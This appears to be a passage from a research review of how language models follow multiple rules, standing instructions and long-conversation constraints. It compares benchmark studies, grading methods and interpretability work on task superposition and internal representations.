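The first paper's figure for GPT-4o mini was 37 or 38 rules at a level of 95%. The follow-up, Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, gives 36.4 rules at a level of 50%. These figures cannot describe the same quantity, because the model would then be 95% accurate with 37 rules and 50% accurate with 36. Several things changed between the papers:

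- **What counts as a failure.** The first paper compared the answer with the correct text line by line. If the model skipped or repeated a line, the program marked correct replacements further on as wrong. The follow-up aligns the two texts and judges only the words that kept their place. At most 16% of the failures in the first paper were wrong replacements in the right place.
- **Which tasks count.** The first paper left out loads at which every answer fell apart. The follow-up includes them and adds new tasks.
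- **The statistical model.** Tasks with the same load differ in difficulty, and the follow-up allows the size of these differences to change with the load. Over the tested range of rules, the estimated odds of a correct replacement then fall about 30-fold instead of 8-fold.
- **The level.** Lowering it from 95% to 50% raises the capacity of any model that declines steadily.

Judging only the words that kept their place should also raise the capacity, while the new tasks and the steeper decline probably lower it. The two results are close by coincidence, and neither confirms the other.

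Kutomanov dropped the 95% level because capacities at that level depended too much on assumptions about how tasks differ. In an earlier version of the analysis, one measure of how long a text GPT-4o mini could handle was either 5,071 words or 1.9 words, depending on the number of rules assumed. The 50% level avoids this problem, but Kutomanov concedes that it is far below the accuracy anyone would want in practice.

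| Model | Rules at 50% correct (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.4 (32.8–40.4) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 34.3 (29.8–39.4) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.5 (20.9–26.4) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.8 (15.3–23.2) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 17.0 (15.8–18.1) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.6 (13.4–15.9) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 10.0 (8.0–12.6) |

GPT-4o mini ranks first, which is odd because it is the oldest of the OpenAI and Google models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning has the lowest capacity, yet the number of rules hardly affected its replacements within the tested range. Its low figure probably reflects the effect of a rule's position in the list, because all seven models followed later rules less reliably. The capacities are therefore more the results of a particular formula than direct counts of the rules a model can hold.

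When GPT-4o mini got a required replacement wrong, it used another rule's word 14% of the time and otherwise left the word unchanged or wrote something else. Using another rule's word is a binding error, and it shows that the model can mix up rules even when the task keeps them separate. The model also replaced words that no rule mentioned, which the first paper had not counted. With only one rule, these changes were over 20 times as common as failed replacements in a subset of answers with intact lines, so they do not depend on competition between rules.

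Both papers are preprints by an independent researcher. Another researcher, Dipankar Sarkar, found the uncounted changes by reanalysing the published data. The discovery is a good argument for publishing data, and also a reason to treat the exact capacities as provisional.

### Up to twelve constraints on an essay

Vasileva returned to ordinary writing, but with more varied and often harder constraints. In a typical prompt, the model must write a short essay about renewable energy in exactly three paragraphs, without the letter "e" or any word longer than eight letters, and include the words "solar", "carbon" and "wind". The benchmark has 36 types of constraint. A program combines them at random in sets of up to twelve and rejects any combination that its checks find impossible.

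Averaged over fifteen models, the success rate per constraint with *k* constraints was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

so each additional constraint reduced it to about 92% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted the formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of only 0.2 percentage points. With eight constraints, models met each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time.

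The smooth average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Number at which under half of answers met them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |
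| Average of all 15 | 70.7% | 55.7% | 40.7% | 29.2% | – |

Some of the decline comes from limits on output length rather than from losing track of constraints. Most models could write at most 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. When Vasileva raised the limit to 16,384 for Claude Opus 4.7, the model rose from tenth place to second. In a later experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro's performance fell far less with each added constraint when it was allowed to write more, and it failed half of its prompts at five constraints instead of three.

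Vasileva concludes that the joint score collapses because failures accumulate across constraints, and that the constraints need not interfere with each other for this to happen. This explains why the joint score is so much lower than the success rate per constraint, but not why that rate falls as constraints are added. For GPT-5.5, the falling rate accounts for most of the drop in the joint score. If it had met each of eight constraints 98.4% of the time, as it did with one, and failures were independent, 88% of its answers would have met all eight. At its actual rate of 80.2%, the same calculation gives 17%.

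### Planning, correction and retries

If accumulation drives the collapse, more attempts should help a model but better organisation should not. Vasileva tested this on three models at a time. Telling models to plan before writing made no difference overall. The fitted curves give a 64% success rate per constraint at eight constraints, with or without the instruction. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, did slightly worse on the joint score when told to plan.

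In the tests by Harada and colleagues, more reasoning effort did help o3-mini follow ten writing rules. The results need not conflict, because asking a model for a plan does not necessarily make it reason for longer, and strong models may already plan without being asked.

Giving models a second pass to check and revise their answers raised the joint score by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude Opus 4.7. Taking five answers per prompt and keeping any that met all constraints raised the joint scores of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 22 to 24 points. If the five attempts had been independent, the scores should have risen by 51 to 54 points. The answers nearly always differed in wording, but the models kept failing on the same prompts.

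### How independent are the failures?

Vasileva's main evidence against interference is that failures on different constraints are only weakly correlated. The average correlation is 0.067, and more than half of the pairs are within 0.05 of zero. But if each constraint were met independently at the average rate of 40.7%, only 0.407⁸ = 0.08% of answers would meet all eight. The actual share is 5.7%, about 75 times as high.

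Averaging over unequal models causes part of this gap. Suppose one model meets 80% of constraints and another meets none. Their average is 40%, and raising that to the eighth power gives a 0.07% chance of meeting all eight constraints. But the better model meets all eight 17% of the time (0.8⁸), so the average for the two models is about 8%. Raising the score of each of Vasileva's fifteen models to the eighth power before averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone contributes three quarters of that.

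Differences in difficulty between prompts can have the same effect. If a model meets 90% of constraints in half of its prompts and 50% in the other half, its average is 70%, which suggests that it would meet all eight constraints in 6% of prompts. It would actually meet all eight in 43% of the easier prompts and almost none of the harder ones, or 22% overall.

This happens only if whole prompts differ in difficulty. If a program picks easy and hard constraints independently at random, some prompts get only easy ones, but in many others a hard constraint makes an otherwise easy set hard, and the two effects cancel exactly. Vasileva's program does not pick constraints independently, because it rejects most combinations and favours constraints that go well together. A prompt's topic may also affect its difficulty. The disappointing result of the retries is good evidence that prompts do differ,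 since a model that fails by chance should often succeed on another attempt.

Individual models also tend to break several constraints at once when they fail. With five constraints, Claude Opus 4.7 met each one 80.2% of the time, so independent failures would leave 33% of its answers perfect, but at least half were. GPT-5.5 got at least half of its answers completely right with six constraints, where independent failures would leave 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so with three constraints, where independent failures would leave 37%.

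Refusals are one likely reason. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the possible tasks they failed, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. Models also had to mark where their answer began and ended. DeepSeek V4 Pro left out the marks in 27% of its responses, and the program then checked everything the model wrote, including its reasoning. For each pair of constraints, Vasileva used the median correlation across models, which hides strong correlations that occur in only a few models.

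Even a weak correlation matters when an answer must meet all eight constraints. If every pair of constraints had a correlation of 0.067, the expected average would rise from 1.5% to just under 3% under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial). Differences between prompts and stronger correlations in some AI models could account for the rest.

Vasileva also compares the joint scores with a prediction that assumes the constraints are independent, and finds that models do better than predicted with up to eleven constraints. This comparison doesn't cleanly test independence, because the prediction uses each constraint's average success rate over all loads, which is too low when there are few constraints. As a result, models beat the prediction by 26 percentage points even with a single constraint, where independence is irrelevant.

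The failures are thus close to independent for most pairs of constraints, but not across whole answers, where they cluster. This clustering makes joint scores higher than multiplying the individual success rates would predict. It is no reason to doubt that the success rate per constraint falls.

### Constraints that apply to every word

As instructions are added, compliance falls much faster for some constraints than for others. In Vasileva's tests, models avoided a forbidden word 90% of the time across all loads, wrote without digits 83% of the time and included required words 80% of the time. Structural constraints, such as an exact number of words or sentences, lost their baseline success about twice as fast as vocabulary constraints.

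Performance tended to decline fastest on constraints that models came close to meeting but rarely met. When every word had to be different, answers scored 78.6% on a measure that gives partial credit, but only 28.4% passed. Vasileva suggests that models must track such constraints continuously, which draws on a limited resource that other constraints also use.

Small chances of failure that add up within a single constraint could produce much the same pattern. A ban on repeated words, for example, is a separate test at every word. If a model avoids repetition 98% of the time at each of 50 words, the whole text passes 36% of the time. If other constraints lower the per-word rate to 96%, the text passes 13% of the time. A small load effect at each word can therefore greatly reduce the pass rate for this constraint, while the pass rate for a rule that the model can satisfy with one word barely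 changes. Kutomanov makes a related point about rules such as "no commas", which a text fails with one comma just as it would with twenty.

This explanation does not fit every case. A ban on a letter also applies to every word, but models given eight or more constraints kept 95% of their original success rate on it. In 71% of the genuine failures, the forbidden letter first appeared in the first fifth of the text, so models that got past the opening usually avoided it throughout.

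### Rules that conflict

Vasileva found few signs that specific pairs of constraints drive the decline. The strongest correlations, around 0.5, were between constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, an answer with one sentence too many breaks both a constraint on the number of sentences and a constraint that the first letters of the sentences spell a word. This shared cause of failure does not show that either constraint makes the other harder to follow.

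*Instruction Stacking Collapse*, by Anand and Chattaraj, gives a very different impression. In their example, GPT-5-mini was told to write valid JSON, which conflicted directly with several of its other instructions.

Vasileva's program removes many such conflicts before testing. It rejects about 32% of combinations with four constraints, 82% with eight and 98% with twelve. In the paper's description, the program blocks a rule to answer only in JSON from appearing with any of twelve others, including bullet lists, tables and most rules about sentences. This description is evidently of an earlier version of the benchmark, because the JSON rule is not among the final 36 constraints. Constraints that never appear together cannot produce a correlation, so Vasileva's finding applies only to the pairs that the program allowed.

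Vasileva deliberately included pairs of constraints that could not both be met, and the models usually met one of them. When a prompt banned a letter but required a word containing it, such as banning "e" and requiring "telephone", the models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. When one rule banned digits and another required whole numbers with a given sum, they kept to the ban 91% of the time and never met the other rule.

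The filter therefore probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A direct test would run Anand and Chattaraj's rules through Vasileva's filter and measure how much conflict remains. Some probably would, because such a filter removes only impossible combinations. The line limit and the licence text, for example, are compatible, yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never kept lines short when it had to follow all six style rules.

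Filtering also affects the results for long lists, because the sets of twelve constraints that survive it are unusually compatible. A person who writes twelve rules without checking them is likely to include some that conflict, and may see a steeper decline than Vasileva measured.

### Order, wording and format

Several studies found that how well a model follows an instruction depends on where the instruction appears in the list. Kutomanov cites work by Li and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more often included required words from early in the list, while two small Llama models more often included later ones. Zeng and colleagues found that models did best when the hardest constraints came first. In IFScale, models missed late instructions noticeably more often than early ones when there were 150 to 200 instructions, but not when there were few or extremely many.

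Vasileva shuffled the constraints in every prompt and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in success. The prompts had at most twelve constraints, so this agrees with IFScale's results for short lists. It could also be that some models favor earlier constraints and others favor later ones, which would cancel out in the average. When the lists in IFScale were very long, errors may have spread evenly because the models were missing instructions throughout the list.

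The layout of a rule list seems to matter less than its length. Eliav varied the format of the rules and put them either in the system prompt, which a developer writes, or in the user's message. According to Kutomanov, placement mattered about as much as format, but the same placement helped some models and harmed others, and no format was best for all of them.

Small changes in wording can have larger effects. Dong and colleagues gave models several close variants of each task and counted the task as solved only if the model succeeded on every variant. GPT-5, the most robust model, lost 18.3% of its original score, and the least robust lost 61.8%. Part of this drop is again due to accumulation, because a model with a small chance of failing each variant is more likely to fail at least one. The result is still a reason not to compare scores from differently worded benchmarks.

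### Grading by program and by model

The choice of grader can change the result more than the number of instructions does. Harada and colleagues graded the same answers with a program and with GPT-4o.

| Instructions | Fully correct according to the program | Fully correct according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

With ten instructions, GPT-4o accepted three times as many answers as the program, which makes the decline look much milder than it was. The judge seems to have been about as lenient with ten instructions as with five. Assuming it accepted every correct answer, it accepted 57% of the faulty ones with five instructions and 56% with ten. Its score was more inflated at ten because more of the answers were faulty. Judges can also be biased toward their own answers. In an experiment that Kutomanov describes, GPT-4o and Gemini each gave their own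 answers higher marks.

Programs make mistakes in checking answers too. Vasileva audited an earlier version of the benchmark and found that about 10% of the recorded failures were doubtful or wrong. The most common problem was a remark about the rules. For example, a model would write an essay without the letter "j" and then add a note that it had avoided "j". Checking only the text marked as the answer removes most of these errors. Programs also pass answers that should fail. Of the answers that passed a rule requiring blocks of code, 82% contained empty blocks.

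Such mistakes add up across rules, as a model's own mistakes do. If a program wrongly rejects 1% of correct results on each rule, it will reject almost 10% of perfect answers to ten rules. Some mistakes look like interference because they occur only when certain rules are combined. In the audited version, one rule required a numbered list in the right order and another banned digits. Some models satisfied both by writing "one" and "two" in front of the items, but the program recognised only digits and marked the correct order as wrong. In other cases, a model wrote the right number of sentences and the required block of code, but the program counted full stops in the code as sentence endings.

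## Keeping a standing instruction while doing something else

The rules in a long list usually describe one piece of text, so a model works on all of them as it writes. A standing instruction, however, can be unrelated to the task. For example, a user might ask for a series of calculations and want every answer to end with a certain phrase. Nothing in the arithmetic serves as a reminder to add the phrase, so the model has to keep following that instruction while it calculates. This is closer to holding two goals at once than following a list of rules is.

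Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right later moment, such as posting a letter on the way to work. People forget more often when they have a demanding task to do in between. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether language models do too.

### How a second task affects the rule

Mittal started with 90 prompts that each combine a small writing task with a format rule, such as writing an article in capital letters. A program checked whether the answers followed the rule. Mittal then added a second task to the end of the prompts.

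| Second task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86% | 89% | 89% |
| trivia question | 82% | 83% | 88% |
| multiple-choice question | 82% | 77% | 86% |
| one arithmetic problem | 84% | 79% | 82% |
| three arithmetic problems | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| five arithmetic problems | 67% | 72% | 70% |
| news article to summarise | 78% | 79% | 87% |

Adding a second task always lowered compliance, by between 1 and 20 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 2–21%). DeepSeek kept the rule more often with three problems than with one, so the losses do not simply grow with the amount of work. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for o4-mini with five problems runs from 54% to 80%. The average answer also grew from 538 tokens to 1,150 with five problems, which gives a model more opportunities to break a rule that covers every word.

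Mittal read the 187 answers in which a model did the second task correctly but broke a rule it had kept when given no second task. Mittal classified 169 of them as keeping the rule in one part of the answer and breaking it in another. In one case, o4-mini had to write a rap that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, then summarise an article. It ended the rap correctly but then wrote the summary, which broke the rule against further words. In another, it had to name three dogs in bullet points and solve a problem about balloons. It gave three names, then wrote its calculation as a second list, so the program counted seven items instead of three.

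A person might also have taken these rules to cover only the first task. The model remembered the rules but applied them to less of the answer than the program did. This ambiguity probably explains part of the drop in compliance with rules about the end of an answer, which were among the worst affected. When one arithmetic problem was added, DeepSeek's compliance with a required ending fell by 50 points, though that figure is based on only six different prompts. Other failures look more like forgetting. When told to use no commas in its response, DeepSeek avoided them while rewriting a sentence and then used two in the arithmetic.

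Mittal also tested a prompt that put the rule first, under a heading that called it important, and ended with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions. Compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But this prompt also left out the original writing task, so the models had only one task and the rule could only apply to that one. The reminder explains little of the improvement. In a separate test that changed only the reminder, it raised the share of answers that kept all their rules by an average of 2 to 6 points, depending on the model. The effect in individual conditions, each with ten prompts, ranged from a 30-point loss to a 30-point gain.

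### How the rule affects the task

Keeping a standing instruction can also make a model worse at its main task. In Mittal's tests on single arithmetic problems, adding a format rule lowered accuracy from 93% to 86% for o4-mini, from 88% to 84% for DeepSeek and from 94% to 83% for Llama. The rule lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points on multiple-choice questions and had almost no effect on trivia. Mittal also reports a drop from 93% to 27% for o4-mini in arithmetic, but this compares one problem without the rule to three problems with it. o4-mini scored 54% with five problems, twice its score with three, so something besides load must have affected these results. The way the program read answers, by taking the last number in each response, may have contributed.

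Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed a more careful test in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They collected the problems that a model solved without extra rules. From each correct answer, they derived five rules that the answer already satisfied, about its length, keywords, style, method and structure. They then gave the model the same problem with these rules attached. The model had already produced a correct answer that met all five, so the rules could not make the problem unsolvable.

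Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of 21 models, still solved 97% of the mathematics problems, 93% of the programming problems and 85% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini kept 94% of its successes in mathematics but only 51% in programming.

In mathematics, rewording alone accounts for about half of this loss on average. A model may solve a problem once and fail it when the wording changes, so Qi and colleagues reworded the problems to the same length as the versions with rules. Six models still solved 93% to 98% of the reworded problems, compared with 86% to 91% of those with rules. The researchers did not report the same check for programming, where the losses were larger.

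The rules may also be harder than they look. An answer can have 143 words by chance, but a model has to plan and count to write 143 words on purpose. When the researchers added one rule at a time, rules about length hurt performance the most in mathematics and in the questions that combined facts. In some failures, the model reasoned incorrectly. In others, it found the right solution, but the added rules led it to leave out something else the task required, such as a unit.

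### More attention to the rules in failed answers

Qi and colleagues also measured attention in seven models as they solved mathematics problems. For each attention head at each step, they found the smallest set of tokens that together received half of the attention. They calculated how many of those tokens belonged to the rules, relative to the rules' share of the text. This ratio was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end.

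They suggest that too much attention to the rules interferes with reasoning. The measurement fits that explanation and shows that the models didn't fail because they ignored the rules. But it cannot show whether the extra attention caused the failures. A model may attend to a rule more often when it has trouble fitting its solution to that rule, and a difficult rule could cause both the extra attention and the failure. The gap is also largest near the end of the answer, where a model usually deals with the required format.

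To test the explanation, researchers would have to reduce attention to the rules during answers likely to fail and see whether more of them succeed. In Gong's N-back experiments, a similar link between attention and errors did not hold up in such a test.

### Fifty turns under the same rule

A standing instruction often has to last for a whole conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations in which a user with an invented background asks an assistant 50 questions in a row. The assistant must follow rules taken from real chatbot conversations, such as writing without pronouns or answering as if to a child. After every turn, another language model judges whether the answer met all the rules in force. In a trial, this judge wrongly rejected about 12% of correct answers, an error that lowers the scores but would not by itself make them decline over the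 conversation.

The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first turn and the last.

| Rules in force | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best |
|---|---|---|
| one, from the start | 26% | 11–12% |
| three, from the start | 38% | 25% |
| one at first, rising to three | 63% | 40% |
| random additions and replacements | 27% | 9% |

The third row partly reflects the number of rules, which rises from one to three during these conversations. But the order in which the rules arrive also seems to matter. In one version, the third rule arrived at turn 11, and from then on the models did worse than when they had received all three rules at the start.

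Some of the decline may simply come from truncation. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the researchers' program dropped the oldest part, which could include the rule itself. The researchers point out that this cannot explain the results when rules were randomly added and replaced, because every rule in force in those conversations was at most 15 turns old. But the number of rules in force can grow during those conversations, so the decline could come from having more rules to follow.

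The best evidence comes from conversations in which the user gave one rule at a time and replaced it every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its initial level with each new rule, then fell again. Neither deletion nor the number of rules can explain this, and the recovery shows that the models could still follow a rule late in a long conversation. Accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than after the first rule. Proactive interference is one possible reason, since the old rules and the answers that followed them were still in the conversation, but the experiment does not isolate it.

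### Deleted instructions

An AI agent that works for hours can produce far more text than its context window holds, so the program that runs it may replace the older text with a summary. Suppose a user tells an agent to ask before it deletes any file, and the summary later lists the folders the agent has sorted but omits this instruction. The instruction is then no longer in the model's input, so better attention could not recover it. A summary can also weaken an instruction, for example by turning "ask before deleting" into "the user is cautious about deletions".

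Losing an instruction when the program summarises the input looks the same from the outside as interference. In both cases, the agent follows the instruction for a long time and then stops. Restating the instruction would help in either case, so a recovery after a reminder does not reveal the cause. Checking the text the model received just before the mistake shows whether the instruction was still there. If it was missing, the program should keep it in a part of the input that it never summarises. If it was there in full, the cause lies in how the model used it.

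### Prohibitions and required actions

In Mittal's tests, adding an arithmetic problem hardly reduced compliance with prohibitions. Compliance with a ban on certain words did not fall in any of the three models, and compliance with a ban on commas fell only in DeepSeek, by 11 points. Mittal's explanation is that such a ban applies at every word, so the model has to keep applying it, whereas it has to remember a required ending after hundreds of other words.

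Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, reached the opposite conclusion. Models acted as agents investigating a fault in a web application. At the second turn, they read a file with eight format rules, five that prohibited something and three that required an action. After 5 to 25 turns, they had to write a long report on the fault, and a program checked it against every rule.

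Gamage recorded how often four models kept individual rules. The table shows the rates at turn 5 and turn 25.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% | 100% → 100% |
| no code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |
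| include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| end with a set marker | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% | 100% → 100% |

The paper's title is too general for these results. Most of the decline comes from the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, also the ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other prohibitions, including those on headings and the first person, stayed at 87% or higher throughout. Required actions did not always persist either, as Qwen usually left out the marker at the end. Gemma kept every rule at every depth, so long conversations do not always cause the decline.

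The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, models reliably avoided a forbidden word, but some had trouble with a required ending. Models also had trouble with rules about lists, which meant a ban on bullet points in one study and an exact number of them in Mittal's. Most of the conflict comes from the ban on bullet points, which Mittal did not test. The kind of rule seems to matter more than whether it forbids or requires something.

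The task also matters, because technical reports often use bullet points and code blocks, but a model can easily write one without "however". A fairer comparison would ban a feature in some trials and require the same feature in others, such as "never use bullet points" and "always use bullet points". Gamage did compare a prohibition with a requirement rated as equally hard, but these were the ban on bullet points and the requirement to include the incident number, and copying a fixed number into a report is arguably much easier than avoiding bullet points.

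Mistral and Qwen followed the ban on bullet points less often as the number of turns grew, but compliance already differed between rules at turn 5. At that point, three models broke the ban in at least 23% of reports while keeping the other four prohibitions every time. Extra text can also lower compliance without extra turns. When Gamage added about 10,000 tokens describing unrelated cloud software tools, compliance with the ban at turn 5 fell from 73% to 50% in Mistral and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. Length may not be the only cause, since neutral descriptions of similar length reduced compliance much less in two other models than the cloud software descriptions did.

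Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution but did not measure attention. The paper acknowledges that the agent may instead be copying its earlier answers. An agent that includes the incident number in each answer accumulates examples to imitate, whereas one that avoids bullet points leaves no such reminder, and a single slip gives it an example of breaking the rule. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the agent's earlier answers with ones that follow every rule.

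Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at regular intervals, but the experiment did not test this. All eight rules concern format, so the results do not establish how quickly models would stop following a rule with serious consequences, such as a ban on revealing private data, which their training may reinforce.

### A rule against a strong habit

Many models use bullet points out of habit, and the Stroop task measures how well a subject follows a goal that conflicts with a habit. Patel, Wang and Fan used it in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, a 2025 preprint published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet images containing 1 to 40 words and asked the models either to read the words or to name the colours of the letters.

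*Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o named the colours correctly 91% of the time when shown five colour words in mismatched colours, but 1% of the time when shown 20 or 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate on longer lists than GPT-4o did, but fell to 10% with 40 words. Both models had gone back to reading the words. They named the colours almost perfectly when the pictures contained rows of the letter X instead of words, so poor colour vision and the length of the list cannot explain the drop.

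Accumulated errors do not explain the 1% score either. Even if an answer counted only when the whole list was right, a model that completes 91% of five-word lists should complete about 69% of 20-word lists. Guessing among a handful of colours would also get more than 1% of the words right. GPT-4o was consistently doing the other task, as expected if the instruction no longer determined its answer. Its own output may have made this worse, because after a model has read out one word, the obvious way to extend the list is to read the next.

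A model can also recognise the task without doing it well. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* describes a conversation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a picture of ten colour words printed in mismatched colours, with no instructions. The model identified the Stroop task but got only seven of the ten words right.

Patel and colleagues argue that transformers lack a mechanism for a goal to suppress a competing response from the outset, and that attention only makes the response less likely. The models' behaviour is consistent with this, but results from two models from 2024 cannot establish a limit of the whole architecture. Patel told Dolan that models which write and run code tend to solve the task perfectly, though he regards that as avoiding the test. He also expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, but thinks they would learn only this task,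 without gaining general control over their habits.

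## What a model can hold in a single pass

Written reasoning helped many of the models described so far, but anything a model works out for a token without writing has to fit into a single pass through its layers. To see whether several things can be active at once, researchers have examined the probabilities a model gives to possible answers before it writes one and the vectors in its middle layers.

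### Several tasks in one prompt

A language model can pick up a task from examples. After lines such as "11 + 26 → 37", it completes "91 + 83 →" with "174". Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed examples of three or four tasks in the same prompt in *EVERYTHING EVERYWHERE ALL AT ONCE*. In one version, the answers to additions were written in digits or in English, French or Spanish words, with 20 examples of each in random order. The last line was a new addition, and nothing in the prompt showed which form its answer should take.

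In one case, Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52%, 13%, 11% and 22%, which left only 2% for everything else. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition. GPT-3.5 and Qwen1.5 72B showed it too, but the split was rarely even. GPT-3.5 gave much more probability to a country's capital than to its continent or its name in uppercase. When the tasks were to give the first or last letter of a word, in lower or upper case, all three models gave almost no probability to the last letter.

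A simple formula roughly describes this behaviour:

P(answer) ≈ Σ P(answer | task) × P(task), summed over the tasks

The model estimates from the examples how likely each task is and weights each task's answer accordingly, so a spread of probability across several answers may mean only that the model is unsure which task to do. To see whether superposition, or doing several tasks in one pass, needs special training, the researchers trained a small transformer on eight tasks, such as returning the second or the sixth character of a string. Each training prompt contained examples of only one task, so training rewarded the model for working out which task applied, not for doing two at once. When a test prompt contained equal numbers of second-character and sixth-character examples, the model gave each answer about half the probability. Even if it was only unsure which task applied, it had to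 find both correct answers in the same pass to give both a high probability.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that a transformer with seven layers can do this for *K* tasks if each attention layer has *K* heads. Their construction works in four steps:

1. The network carries out all *K* tasks on the input of every example, using a separate head for each task.
2. It compares the results with the answer given in the example. A difference close to zero identifies the task that the example belongs to.
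3. It averages these matches over all the examples, which gives each task a weight.
4. It carries out every task on the final question and combines the answers according to the weights.

Each task here has its own units, as the multitasking graph would require, except that all the tasks share one output. The proof shows that suitable connection strengths exist, but training may not find them.

In trained models, the tasks seem to share a vector at some point. Earlier research had found that models encode the task they infer from examples in a task vector, and that copying this vector into another prompt can make the model do that task. In Llama 3 8B, the task vector for a mixed prompt lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, and its position depended on the proportions of the examples. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors also made the model give probability to both answers.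 However, irrelevant answers got more probability than with a mixed prompt, and the split between the two answers followed the proportions less closely, so averaging explains only part of the effect. The two tasks may interfere when they share a vector, or the average may be an unusual input for the later layers.

Larger models can do more tasks in this way. Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters a two-digit number and examples of six tasks: repeating the number, changing its sign, adding one, subtracting one, doubling and squaring. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most likely outputs. With one exception, the count rose with model size. The test is lenient, because an answer can rank sixth with a tiny probability. Also, three of the correct answers are the number itself and its two neighbours, which a model might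 rank highly without working out the tasks.

A model can give probability to the answers to several tasks at once, but after choosing its first token, it usually continues with the answer to only one. The researchers call this generation collapse. For example, if the model begins with the French word for a hundred, it finishes the number in French and doesn't produce the other three answers.

### Reading unspoken words from a model's vectors

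Output probabilities reveal only what a model might write next. To find concepts that a model uses without writing them, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens. The researchers work at Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens estimates which words each direction in the residual stream tends to make the model say:

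1. Take the vector at one token position in a middle layer. Calculate how a tiny change in it would change the final layer's vectors at that position and at all later ones. The table of these effects is a Jacobian matrix.
2. Average the tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging removes effects that depend on a particular context and leaves one matrix, *J*, for each layer.
3. Multiply *J* by the model's own output matrix, *W*, which turns a final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each token now has a direction in the middle layer that makes the model more likely to say it, now or later.
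4. For a new vector *h*, calculate *W* · norm(*J h*), where norm rescales the vector as the model itself does before its output. The tokens with the highest scores form a ranked list, the readout.

When Sonnet completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the readout contains "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vector's components along the directions for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

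The readouts make sense only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers. Before that they are mostly noise, and after it they show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle range a workspace, after global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, people are conscious of the small selection of information that the brain makes available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether the model has experiences.

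A model can do several steps in sequence within a single pass, without writing anything down. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 ranked first in the readout about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 did so about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Replacing 21 with another number changed the answer only when researchers did it near the depth where 21 had appeared. Each step uses some of the model's layers, and the number of layers is fixed, so a single pass has room for only a limited number of steps.

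### How many words are active at once

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many word directions are active in each vector by rebuilding it as a sum of word directions with positive weights. Adding any direction, even a random one, improves the match a little, so they counted directions only until the next one helped no more than a random one would. This count, which they defined as occupancy, was typically about 25 across the workspace layers.

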